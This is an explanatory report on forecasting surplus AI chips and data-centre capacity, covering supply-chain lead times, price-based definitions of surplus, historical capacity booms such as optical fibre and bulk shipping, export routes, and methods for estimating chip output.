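# Forecasting surplus AI chips and data-centre capacity, and where the hardware goes

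## What counts as excess compute, and how AI chips reach their users

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running artificial-intelligence models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind; Google designs its own, the TPU, and Huawei sells the Ascend. Compute is the processing capacity that these chips supply once installed. Companies order chips, buildings and electrical equipment long before the first customer uses them, so they have to guess at demand. If they guess too high, the result is a surplus, or excess compute, meaning capacity that buyers will not take at a price covering its full cost. Forecasting a surplus means estimating how much capacity will exist on some date and how much of it buyers will pay for at that price. Which countries and companies would then get the cheaper hardware, or the use of it, is a separate question, and much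 of the evidence on it concerns export law.

In the summer of 2026 Seoyoung Kim, a finance professor at Santa Clara University, told CNBC that many customers did not know how much computing power they would need the following year, many providers did not know how many GPUs to order, and manufacturers such as Nvidia did not know how many to make (finanzen.at, *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf*, 2026). Investors need forecasts because they own the shares and debt of these firms, including neoclouds, which mainly rent out AI chips and often borrow to buy them. Grid planners need forecasts to decide which data-centre connections to build. Governments that control chip exports need to know how many chips exist and where cheap ones might go. People who estimate who can train large models need the same numbers, because training takes a great many chips at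 once and more people can afford them when rents fall.

### From wafer to paying user

Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, to make the processor dies on silicon wafers. In early 2026, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*, customers had to pay for TSMC capacity about six months before production started, and fabrication and packaging then took another four to six months. A chip designer therefore had to decide how many chips to order up to twelve months before delivery.

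A finished wafer is first tested and cut into dies, which takes one to four weeks. Advanced packaging then joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit beside the processor and feed it data. TSMC's version of this step, CoWoS, takes about eight weeks together with final assembly and testing. These durations come from the *Methodology* for chip-component data published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch AI assumes ten weeks between the finished wafer and the sale of the finished chip, within a range of eight to fourteen. For memory, it assumes eight weeks, with a range extending to sixteen. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the HBM, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, and packaging cannot start until their stacks arrive.

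The packaged chip next goes into a server. Much of Nvidia's hardware passes through server makers, distributors and system integrators before it reaches the cloud company or enterprise that will run it. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* on chip ownership that Nvidia may book a sale when the chip reaches an assembler, and that installation after delivery can take weeks or months. Nvidia said in November 2026 that hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) had brought its new Vera Rubin systems into production in about one month, half the time the previous generation took, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

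AI chips can't be used without a building that has electricity. Sims (2026), in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, gives a typical construction time of 12 to 18 months, so the owner often has to start building before ordering the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Sims also reports a 2026 estimate from analysts at Sightline Climate, who expected 30 to 50 per cent of the US AI data centres due that year to be delayed or cancelled because electrical equipment and power were scarce. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* notes that a single late component can hold up a whole project.

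The chain ends with whoever pays to use the chip. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers of AI models, rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta use many of their own chips for search, advertising and in-house models.

Expanding the factories takes longer than any of these steps. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that TSMC must build new cleanroom space before it can install more machines, and forecasts that its capacity will fall short of demand for two years from March 2026. Buyers respond by committing early. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's obligations to suppliers stood at $390 billion in late October 2026, with about $118 billion of that falling after January 2028. Customers can change their plans within weeks, but commitments this long prevent the supply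 side from adjusting as quickly.

### Four places where a surplus can sit

Excess capacity can be unneeded factory capacity, unsold chips, powered sites without chips, or installed chips without paying users. These can occur alone or together.

Idle factory capacity means unused wafer, memory or packaging lines. Packaging became less tight during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that four big designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took 98 to 99 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging supply around the start of that year, but only 83 to 86 per cent from the second quarter on, after TSMC had expanded capacity. The rest was not necessarily idle, since other designers use CoWoS too. But Epoch AI cites industry reports that stock of one variant, CoWoS-S, was building up while the variant that Nvidia's Blackwell chips need stayed scarce. By contrast, TSMC's 3-nanometre wafer lines, which most new AI chips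 use, could not meet demand by June 2026 even at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026).

Unsold chips are easier to count, but they are also easier to mistake for a surplus. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, but $8.8 billion of it was unfinished work and $3.8 billion was raw materials, both of which a growing manufacturer needs. Epoch AI treats most of the finished goods as chips that will ship in the next quarter. A real surplus arose with the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within US export rules. New US restrictions stopped its sale to China in April 2025, although buyers there still wanted it, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase obligations. Epoch AI estimates that the restrictions stranded 600,000 to 700,000 finished units.

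A powered site without chips has its grid connection, cooling and halls ready, but earns nothing until the chips arrive. Announcements are a poor guide to how many such sites exist. In Britain, applications for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, mostly because of data centres. But *The AI infrastructure paradox*, an opinion piece by a technology executive in TechRadar, points out that a developer can hold a place in the queue without a customer or completed financing. Because those gigawatts are requests, a forecaster estimating this surplus should count only sites that already have power.

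By a compute glut, most people mean installed chips without paying users. The supply chain has delivered the chips, but demand falls short, so owners cut rental prices, as they did for several Nvidia chips in November 2026, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*.

A shortage at one stage can produce a surplus at the stage before it. In a hypothetical quarter, there are wafers for 1.2 million chips, packaging for 1.1 million, memory for 1.0 million and powered data-centre halls for 0.8 million. Memory limits output to 1.0 million chips, which leaves dies for 200,000 chips waiting and some packaging lines idle. Power then limits installation to 0.8 million, so 200,000 finished chips go into storage, even if customers are queuing to use the installed ones.

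Amazon reached roughly this position in October 2026. *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) attributes the pile-up to a lack of electricity at its data centres. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had earlier said on a podcast that he had chips he could not plug in. He blamed a shortage of power and finished buildings, "not a compute glut". Rents support the same explanation for Amazon. In October 2026 the rent for Nvidia's H200 was 160 per cent above its January level, according to Andreessen Horowitz figures cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Chips in a warehouse are missing from the rental market, which helps keep rents up, but a forecast has to count them as supply from the date when they get power.

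The upstream surplus does not always appear, because suppliers can anticipate a bottleneck and limit their capacity to match. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that TSMC was sizing its packaging lines to the wafers it expected to have, since any extra packaging capacity would have sat idle. By then the bottleneck had moved from packaging in late 2024 to memory in late 2025 and then to wafers.

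### Defining surplus by price

At a low enough price someone will use almost any chip, so a definition of surplus has to name a price. Two are useful. The full-cost price is the rent per chip-hour that repays the chip, the building, the finance and the running costs. The shutdown price is the rent below which an owner saves money by switching the chip off. For one year they work out as follows:

- full-cost price = (yearly capital charge + yearly running costs) ÷ hours sold
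- shutdown price = running costs that switching off would save ÷ hours sold

Suppose, for illustration, that an installed H100-class chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server, network and building. Repaying that over five years at 10 per cent interest takes about $10,550 a year. Suppose also that running costs are $2,000 a year, all avoidable, and that the owner sells 7,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. The full-cost price is then about $1.80 an hour and the shutdown price about 30 cents.

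The gap between them is wide because owners spend most of the money before the chip does any work, and electricity is a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, drawing over 10 gigawatts before overheads. That is about 0.7 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, or 1.3 with the rest of the site included. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the larger figure costs around 11 cents an hour. H100s rented for nearly $3 an hour in August 2026, according to udn's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. On these assumptions, the rent could have dropped by nine-tenths before owners had reason to turn the machines off.

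In a surplus, the price of compute would probably stay between these two prices most of the time. Owners would lose part of their investment and order fewer new chips, but they would keep the old ones running, and users would get cheap compute. Every chip may be busy, so high utilisation does not rule out a surplus. Low utilisation does not prove one either, because chips can sit idle for other reasons. Microsoft's *The yield imperative* lists network congestion, failure recovery and the placement of workloads among the factors that determine whether expensive chips produce anything or sit idle. A customer on a fixed contract may also leave chips unused while still paying for them, so the owner still recovers the full cost.

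The threshold is approximate. A neocloud with expensive debt has a higher full-cost price than a hyperscaler that pays in cash. In the example above, selling 5,000 hours instead of 7,000 raises the full-cost price from $1.80 to about $2.50. Old chips also lose value when better ones arrive, so a low rent for one ageing model may reflect its age rather than a wider surplus. When Google or Meta uses its own chips, there is no rent to compare, so the nearest test is whether the company would pay the full cost again for the same capacity. A checkable forecast should therefore name the chip, the length of the contract and the price.

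### Units for counting compute

AI chips differ so much in computing power that a simple count means little, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the figure for Nvidia's H100, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

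US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For example, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000. Chips usually perform half as many 16-bit operations a second, which gives the same TPP. Based on 8-bit figures, a TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100.

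Both units come from specification sheets, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls H100e an imperfect proxy for real performance. H100e does not account for memory, although an H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM and an H100 carries 80. It also leaves out the software that makes one maker's chips easier to use than another's, and it leaves out networking. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, so a million H100e spread over many small owners cannot do the work of a million in one cluster.

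Published totals are also uncertain. In most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals for chip sales, the upper bound is roughly twice the lower bound. Its totals count delivered chips, whether or not the buyer has switched them on, so they would include Amazon's servers in the warehouse but not Nvidia's unsold stock.

### Licences and the ways across a border

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled product to a particular buyer or destination. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules on which chips need a licence for which countries and customers. Licences usually come with limits. From February 2026, the US government allowed Nvidia to ship small amounts of the H200 to named customers based in China, on condition that the chips first passed through the United States for inspection, where they incurred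 a 25 per cent tariff. When Nvidia reported its results for the quarter that ended in April, it had earned no revenue under these licences and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

The simplest route is to sell chips to a foreign buyer, but a company can also keep its chips and site them abroad, as US hyperscalers often do. Rental lets a customer in one country use chips in another over a network, without any hardware moving to the customer. Export lawyers call this remote access. Chinese companies can obtain offshore compute this way, and a US rule of November 2026 has restricted it. Chips can also be resold after the first sale. In September 2026 dealers in China were quoting 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 machine, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, though the price does not establish how the machine had entered the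 country. The remaining route is diversion, the delivery of a controlled chip to a buyer or place that the rules forbid. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips smuggled into China separately from its count of official purchases.

Because of these routes, a chip, its owner and its user can be in three different countries, and sales records may identify none of them. Nvidia assigns revenue to regions by where its direct customer, which may be a server maker, is headquartered. It cautions that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere.

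## Start from earlier capacity booms

A forecaster can start with a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened, and then adjust it for what differs this time. For a compute surplus, the similar cases are industries that expanded quickly to meet rising demand, such as bulk shipping before 2008 and optical fibre around 2000. These cases also show how a surplus can arise even when most companies behave sensibly.

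### Why capacity overshoots

Long building times can produce a surplus without any fall in demand. Suppose, for illustration, that suppliers need two years to add capacity, and that capacity and demand both stand at 1 today. Demand has been doubling every year, so suppliers build for a demand of 4. It then grows by only 30 per cent a year and reaches 1.69, so customers use 42 per cent of the capacity. If suppliers build nothing more and demand keeps growing at 30 per cent, filling it takes another three and a quarter years. In general:

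- utilisation on delivery = [(1 + actual yearly growth) ÷ (1 + expected yearly growth)] raised to the power of the lead time in years

The same misjudgement does more harm when the lead time is longer. At these growth rates, a chip designer who orders one year ahead ends up with 65 per cent utilisation, while the owner of a factory that takes three years to build ends up with 27 per cent.

Orders can also mislead suppliers. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) analyses the bullwhip effect, in which buyers' orders to a supplier swing more than the buyers' own sales, and the swings grow at each step up the chain. One cause is the "rationing game". When a product is scarce and the manufacturer divides it in proportion to orders, each buyer has a reason to order more than it needs.

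Suppose two cloud companies need 100 chips each, and the manufacturer has 150 to divide in proportion to their orders. If both order what they need, each gets 75. If one orders 200 instead, it gets 100 and its rival gets 50, so the rival inflates its next order too. Once both order 200, each gets 75 again, but the manufacturer now has orders for 400 chips when the real need is 200. If it expands output to 300, a third of the chips will have no buyer.

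Earlier researchers had blamed such swings on buyers' misperceptions. Lee and colleagues proved that fully rational buyers would over-order too, and warned that order data from a shortage can be worse than having no data when planning capacity. Free cancellation increases the over-ordering. As a remedy, they describe a common contract in which the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30 per cent four weeks later and by up to 15 per cent four weeks after that, and must then take what it asked for. A binding order for AI chips is therefore better evidence of demand than one the buyer can cancel.

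Lead times amplify the swings even without rationing. A buyer who sees sales rise expects part of the rise to last, and orders enough to cover the whole wait for delivery. If ρ is the share of a rise that carries over from one period to the next, and v is the number of periods between order and delivery, the model of Lee and colleagues gives:

- variance of orders ÷ variance of sales = 1 + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(v+1))(1 − ρ^(v+2)) ÷ (1 − ρ)

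With ρ at 0.7, orders have 1.7 times the variance of sales when delivery is immediate, and 4.4 times when it takes four periods.

Investors add to the overshoot when they expect high returns to last. Bulk carriers, the ships that transport iron ore, coal and grain, take 18 to 36 months to build and deliver. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2013) covers this market from 1976 to 2011. The daily rent of a five-year-old mid-sized ship rose from $5,325 in 2001 to $61,000 in December 2007, and its price rose from $14 million to $89 million. Outstanding orders for new ships grew from under 10 per cent of the fleet in December 2001 to over 75 per cent in August 2008. An investor who bought a ship in December 2007 lost 76 per cent over the following year, and by 2011 rents and prices had almost returned to their 2001 levels.

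New ships arrive slowly, so rents would jump and fall back even if every owner forecast perfectly. The evidence of error is that returns were predictable. Across the whole period, high rents and heavy ordering came before low returns. Greenwood and Hanson explain this with two modest errors. Owners behaved as if about 80 per cent of a jump in demand would persist into the next year, when the true figure was 68 per cent, and they anticipated only about half of their rivals' response. A master's thesis, *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, found the same overconfidence about earnings among owners of container ships, but its result for neglect of rivals was not statistically significant.

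### Optical fibre around 2000

Many new telecoms companies made both errors in the late 1990s. They spent at least $50 billion on fibre-optic networks in a few years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Telecom's Fiber Pipe Dream* (2002). Internet traffic had grown tenfold in both 1995 and 1996, after web browsers appeared, and many people assumed this would continue. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* found that traffic was growing by about 100 per cent a year, although the usual claim was that it doubled every three or four months. Laser Focus World reports that an industry association traced the claim to a 1997 press release from the telecoms company WorldCom and a 1998 US Commerce Department report, which relied on data from 1996 and earlier.

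Under the lead-time formula, traffic that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, while traffic that doubles every year grows fourfold. A company that built for the faster rate but got the slower one would fill 6 per cent of its network. Actual building was less extreme. Capacity between the United States and Europe grew nearly 80-fold between 1997 and early 2002. If traffic on the route doubled each year for five years, it grew 32-fold, so the share of working capacity in use fell to about 40 per cent of its 1997 level. These figures exclude dark fibres, which companies had laid but not connected to equipment.

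Published estimates of the surplus differed widely because they measured different things. Probe Research counted about 40 fibres in service and 570 dark ones across ten of the largest US networks in 2000, so only 7 per cent were in use. Merrill Lynch estimated that carriers were using 35 per cent of their fibre. In March 2001 it also estimated that traffic filled an average of 3 per cent of active capacity, and many people wrongly concluded that 97 per cent of the networks stood idle. Hardy (2002), in *Is too much fiber not enough?*, explains that carriers build for peak traffic and that a new network should be mostly empty in its first years. Merrill Lynch put the historical average at 15 per cent and, using a revised method, estimated 10.7 per cent for 2002, which would make US networks about 70 per cent as busy as usual. Forecasters of AI compute also need to know what utilisation is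 normal before they call a low number a surplus.

Some in the industry denied there was a glut. OFS Fitel, a fibre maker, multiplied the 10.7 per cent average use by an assumed peak-to-average ratio of ten, got peak use of 107 per cent, and predicted a shortage by the winter of 2002. Merrill Lynch thought the ratio was five or six, which would put peak use at 54 to 64 per cent. The shortage did not come, and in April 2003 the research firm TeleGeography found that construction of new networks had stopped, according to Lightwave's *Bankrupt carriers avoiding price wars, according to TeleGeography research* (2003).

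Falling prices were an earlier warning sign. Mark's *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (2002) reports that the price of capacity between major US and European cities had fallen by about 70 per cent in each of the previous three years, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the starting price. The upfront price of one standard line from New York to London dropped from about $14 million in 1997 to $350,000 in 2002. These falls were hard to interpret at the time, because better equipment was cutting costs and the new companies had always planned to undercut older ones. Fibre makers were affected late and severely. Lightwave's *Corning estimates fiber market down 50% in 2002; optical systems down 60%* (2003) reports Corning's estimate that worldwide fibre sales halved in 2002 and that long-haul sales fell by 70 per cent. Odlyzko estimated at the time that traffic was still roughly doubling every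 year.

The surplus lasted about five years. Lightwave's *Growing pains* (2006) reports that TeleGeography declared it over in 2006. By then, growing traffic had used up spare capacity on many undersea cables, and mergers had reduced the number of sellers.

Foreign telecoms companies bought some of the assets cheaply. In November 2004 VSNL of India agreed to pay $130 million for an undersea network, according to Tyco International's *Tyco To Sell Its Tyco Global Network To India's VSNL* (2004). Business Standard's *VSNL acquires Tyco for $130 million* gives the network's length as 60,000 kilometres, so the price was about $2,200 a kilometre. Another Indian group, Reliance, had agreed in October 2003 to buy FLAG Telecom for $207 million, according to Converge Digest. Some buyers had not been able to afford such networks before. US research universities, for example, acquired over 2,500 route-miles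 of dark fibre from one wholesaler in 2003, according to Corbato and Cotter (2005).

US telecom carriers may have physically overbuilt less than their advertised networks suggested. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the routes that carriers owned from those they swapped with or leased from each other, and finds excessive entry only when it counts the shared routes, which two companies could both advertise. AI capacity is easy to double-count in the same way, since a neocloud and the hyperscaler that rents its chips may both announce them.

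### Memory, graphics cards and China's data centres

Memory makers went through a shorter glut in 2023, after pandemic demand faded. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz puts the industry's losses at over $20 billion, including 14.88 trillion won at Samsung's chip division and 7.73 trillion won at SK Hynix. The first sign was a steep fall in prices, and manufacturers then cut wafer production by up to 40 per cent. The AI boom made the glut worse at first, because companies put off buying ordinary servers to pay for GPUs. Server shipments fell by 22 per cent that year.

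The owners of the surplus factories kept them and converted lines to HBM, which needs about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory. The cuts and conversions helped make ordinary memory so scarce that contract prices nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures in TechRadar. A surplus of AI chips is therefore likely to reduce investment, and may end in scarcity a few years later.

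Two surpluses of graphics cards had a different cause, a fall in demand from miners of cryptocurrencies such as Ether, who used the cards to earn coins. When coin prices fell in 2018 and again in 2022, miners bought fewer cards and sold used ones, largely to people who wanted them for games. Nvidia could not tell exactly how many of its cards had gone to miners, so the size of both surpluses is uncertain. In the financial year that ended in January 2023, its revenue stayed at about $27 billion while its gross margin fell from 64.9 to 56.9 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*. That is about $2.2 billion less gross profit, which reflects both the card surplus and weak demand from gamers. Margins later rose above 70 per cent, mainly because of AI chips, so the recovery does not show when the card surplus ended. Suppliers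 of AI chips face a similar risk if they rely on one use whose customers can all leave at once.

China had idle data centres and a shortage of the best chips at the same time. In late 2024, Che reported in *Tech war* that the country had more than 250 data centres finished or under construction, as local governments tried to stimulate their economies. An official at the State Information Centre had warned in April 2024 that construction was outpacing demand. An HSBC analyst told Che that some state-backed centres sat idle because they were too small or too far from the big cities. Many projects also had tacit orders to prefer Chinese chips, which were harder to link into large clusters and could run only certain models. Companies that wanted to use foreign models needed Nvidia's cards, whose sale the United States restricted.

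The size of this surplus is uncertain. A widely used figure of less than 5 per cent utilisation is for ordinary processors in privately owned servers, so it is weak evidence about AI chips. It is also unclear when the idle centres found users, or who took them over. But the shortage at the top of the market lasted, judging by the prices dealers were still asking for H100 machines in September 2026. A national total of installed compute would have hidden both the surplus and the shortage, so a forecast should separate chips by quality and location.

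### How AI chips differ from dark fibre

Fibre is the comparison investors use most. In October 2026 Ken Griffin, who founded the hedge fund Citadel, recalled that companies had built more fibre than there was demand for, and warned that GPU rents would go into "freefall" if the same happened with chips. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the US president, has warned of "dark GPUs", according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA’s $500 Billion AI Financing Plan Faces Risk*. He thought the main danger was too many companies building at once, rather than weak demand.

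Prices work in a similar way for fibre and chips, because most of the cost of both comes before the first customer. But fibre companies had a large reserve of capacity. The big US networks had 14 unused, or dark, fibres for every one in service, and new equipment kept raising the amount of data each fibre could carry. An AI chip can't be upgraded in this way. Chips in storage, like those in Amazon's unpowered servers, are a kind of reserve, but they lose value while they sit unused.

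Ageing also affects how long a surplus would last. Fibre makers design their product to last 25 or 30 years, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. In the earlier example, demand took three and a quarter years to fill the excess. If a fifth of the remaining capacity dropped out of use each year, the gap would close in just under two years. It would probably take longer than that for chips, because owners will keep running old ones while rents stay above the shutdown price. Faster ageing also gives owners less time to wait for a recovery. A company that bought fibre in 2001 could still sell capacity on it in 2006, whereas a five-year-old GPU would have to compete with several newer generations.

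Buildings and grid connections are more like fibre or the empty ducts around it. Odlyzko wrote on NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, that much of the fibre from around 2000 had probably never carried traffic, because better fibre came on the market. Carriers had often laid four conduits and filled one, and at least some later used the empty ones for newer fibre. He called this an impression and asked other members for data. If he is right, powered sites may keep their value longest in a surplus, since they can house several generations of chips.

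The buyers' finances are different too. Many fibre companies had borrowed to build and could not pay the interest when prices fell. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta can pay for a large part of their AI spending with income from their other businesses, so a drop in rents would not force them to sell hardware. Many neoclouds look more like the fibre companies. Yields on some of CoreWeave's debt had reached 15 per cent by October 2026, IBTimes UK reports. Nvidia is working with banks and private-equity firms on a roughly $500 billion plan to help customers borrow against their GPUs, and Digital Citizen reports that Nvidia is expected to support the chips' resale value. That would shift some of the losses in a bust to Nvidia, but it would make overbuilding easier to finance.

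A wave of bankruptcies might not push prices down further. In 2002 the consultant Russ McGuire told the Los Angeles Times that insolvent carriers would start another price war once the courts had written off their debts. But by April 2003 TeleGeography found that these carriers were avoiding price wars and prices had begun to stabilise.

### A rough base rate

Bulk shipping, fibre, memory, Chinese data centres and the two rounds of graphics cards all ended in surplus. A forecaster can learn almost nothing from them about the probability of a surplus, because booms that end badly are written about more than booms where demand keeps up. Greenwood and Hanson's study of bulk shipping is less open to this objection, since it used 35 years of data, including the quiet years, and still found that heavy investment came before poor returns. It supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often booms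 in other industries end in surplus.

Any estimate of how often booms end in a serious surplus therefore depends on a guess about the forgotten cases. Suppose for each boom that ended in a serious surplus, one to three comparable booms did not. The base rate is then 25 to 50 per cent per boom. If a boom lasts about five years and the risk is the same each year, that becomes 6 to 13 per cent a year, or 11 to 24 per cent over two years. These numbers are illustrative, and adding more famous failures would not improve them. Better evidence would be a full list of industries that, say, doubled their capacity within three years, compiled without regard to what happened next.

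The AI boom itself is a weak test of these rates. It has run for nearly four years, from early 2023 to December 2026, without a general surplus outside China. The chance of four years without a surplus is 79 per cent at the lower yearly rate and 57 per cent at the higher one, so the record fits both. It fits a rate of 40 per cent a year less well, because the chance would then be only 13 per cent.

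Assuming the same risk of a surplus every year is a simplification, because the risk should be highest when capacity ordered near the peak comes into service. In shipping, orders peaked at over 75 per cent of the fleet when most of those ships had yet to arrive, and a new ship can take up to three years. Much of the AI capacity ordered in 2025 and 2026 is not yet running either, so four years without a surplus are less reassuring than they look. When the risk peaks will depend on how fast factories can deliver the chips.

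## Forecast how many AI chips will be made

Chipmakers rarely publish the number of AI chips they sell, so forecasters have to estimate it. They can work top-down, dividing a seller's revenue by the price of a chip, which is better for the recent past, or bottom-up, calculating how many chips the factories can produce, which is better for the next year or so.

### Top-down: revenue divided by price

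Epoch AI uses the top-down method for most of its chip counts. For Nvidia it starts with the "compute" revenue that the company reports each quarter, which leaves out networking equipment and has recently made up 80 to 85 per cent of data-centre sales. It takes off a few per cent for software and cloud services, then splits the rest between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors about the mix. Finally it divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price:

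- chips sold = hardware revenue × the model's share of revenue ÷ average price

None of these inputs is exact, so Epoch AI gives each a range and runs the calculation many times with values drawn from the ranges. This produces a median and a 90 per cent interval.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $75.2 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026). If 80 per cent of that came from compute and 97.5 per cent of the compute revenue came from hardware, Nvidia earned $58.7 billion from compute hardware. If we assume for simplicity that every chip was a B300, the top model of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, then at $43,000 each Nvidia sold 1.36 million. Epoch AI's price range of $38,000 to $49,000 per chip gives 1.2 to 1.5 million.

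Price is the weakest input even for Nvidia, where the evidence is best. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's accounts attributed about $126 billion of revenue to those chips, which implies 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million. Its Blackwell estimate of 2.54 million chips was about 15 per cent below the 3 million that Nvidia disclosed. Huang had put the Blackwell figure at 6 million GPUs because he counted each of the two processor dies in a package as a GPU, so treating his figure as a count of packages would double the supply.

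Estimating the number of Google's TPUs takes more guesswork, because Google buys them through Broadcom, which reports AI revenue but doesn't say how much comes from Google. Epoch AI subtracts Broadcom's networking sales, estimates Google's share of the rest, and divides that by a price per chip based on the cost of the dies, memory, packaging and other parts. A TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make. If Broadcom keeps a gross margin of 60 per cent, the price is $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $12,500, close to Epoch AI's median of $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would raise the estimated number of chips by half.

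The same arithmetic turns a company's revenue guidance into a short-term forecast. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in the last quarter of its 2026 financial year, up from $16.7 billion in the quarter before, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). If 40 per cent of that revenue comes from networking and Google accounts for 85 per cent of the rest, as Epoch AI assumed for an earlier quarter, then at $12,000 per TPU Google would receive about 920,000 TPUs.

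Epoch AI's revisions suggest that its intervals are too narrow for custom chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that Amazon had shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025. It had inferred the number partly from the size of Amazon's data centres. Amazon then disclosed that the number was 1.4 million, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the estimate was cut from about 2.5 million, a factor of 1.8. In another revision that winter, Epoch AI assumed that Google had switched to new TPU models faster than previously thought. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5 per cent, but their estimated computing capacity rose by 36 per cent.

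### Bottom-up: the smallest of three limits

The scarcest of three inputs (processor dies, packaging and HBM) sets the limit on output:

- limit from dies = wafers × dies per wafer × share of dies that work ÷ dies per chip
- limit from packaging = packaging wafers × packages per wafer
- limit from memory = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip
- chips made = the smallest of the three × share of packages that work

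TSMC makes nearly 99 per cent of the wafers for the ten largest players in custom server chips, according to Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2025), so much of the forecasting consists of tracking one manufacturer. A rough forecast can fit on a page, but commercial ones are much more detailed. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model*, for example, covers more than 85 chip models, from wafer starts to installed capacity.

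This example assumes that Nvidia makes only B300s in 2026 and keeps its 2025 shares of packaging and memory. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity was 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites industry estimates of 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. If capacity rises steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, it will total about 1.02 million wafers over the year. Nvidia's 2025 share of 58.5 per cent would give it about 600,000 of them.

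About 16 B300 packages fit on a round wafer 300 millimetres across, because each needs a rectangle of roughly 52 by 55 millimetres. That rectangle holds two dies, with eight memory stacks along two sides. Each die is close to 26 by 33 millimetres, the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, and each memory stack is about 11 millimetres square. At 16 packages per wafer, packaging allows 9.6 million chips.

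For memory, Epoch AI puts worldwide HBM sales at $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, a year's sales would be $44.8 billion, and Nvidia's 69 per cent share would be $31 billion. At an assumed $15 a gigabyte, a 36-gigabyte stack costs $540, so Nvidia could buy about 57 million stacks, enough for 7.2 million chips with eight stacks each.

The supply of dies is the hardest to estimate, because Nvidia competes for wafers with the makers of phone and computer chips. TSMC's 5-nanometre lines, which include the variant used for Blackwell, produced about 576,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia used somewhat over 250,000 advanced wafers in all of 2025. If it secures 400,000 for 2026, each wafer holds 60 dies, and two-thirds of the dies work, it would have 16 million good dies, enough for 8 million two-die chips.

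Packaging sometimes fails, and then the dies and memory in the package are lost too. With an assumed loss of 10 per cent, the limits in millions of finished chips are:

| | Starting case | 20% more memory | Also 25% more wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit from dies | 7.2 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Limit from packaging | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Limit from memory | 6.5 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| **Chips made** | **6.5** | **7.2** | **7.8** |

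Memory limits output at first, but adding 20 per cent more of it raises output by only 11 per cent, because the dies run out. More wafers then help until memory is short again. Changing the chip design can relieve a shortage just as a new factory can. The older B200 carries 192 gigabytes of memory instead of 288, so the original memory supply would be enough for 9.7 million B200s, and dies would be the limit from the start.

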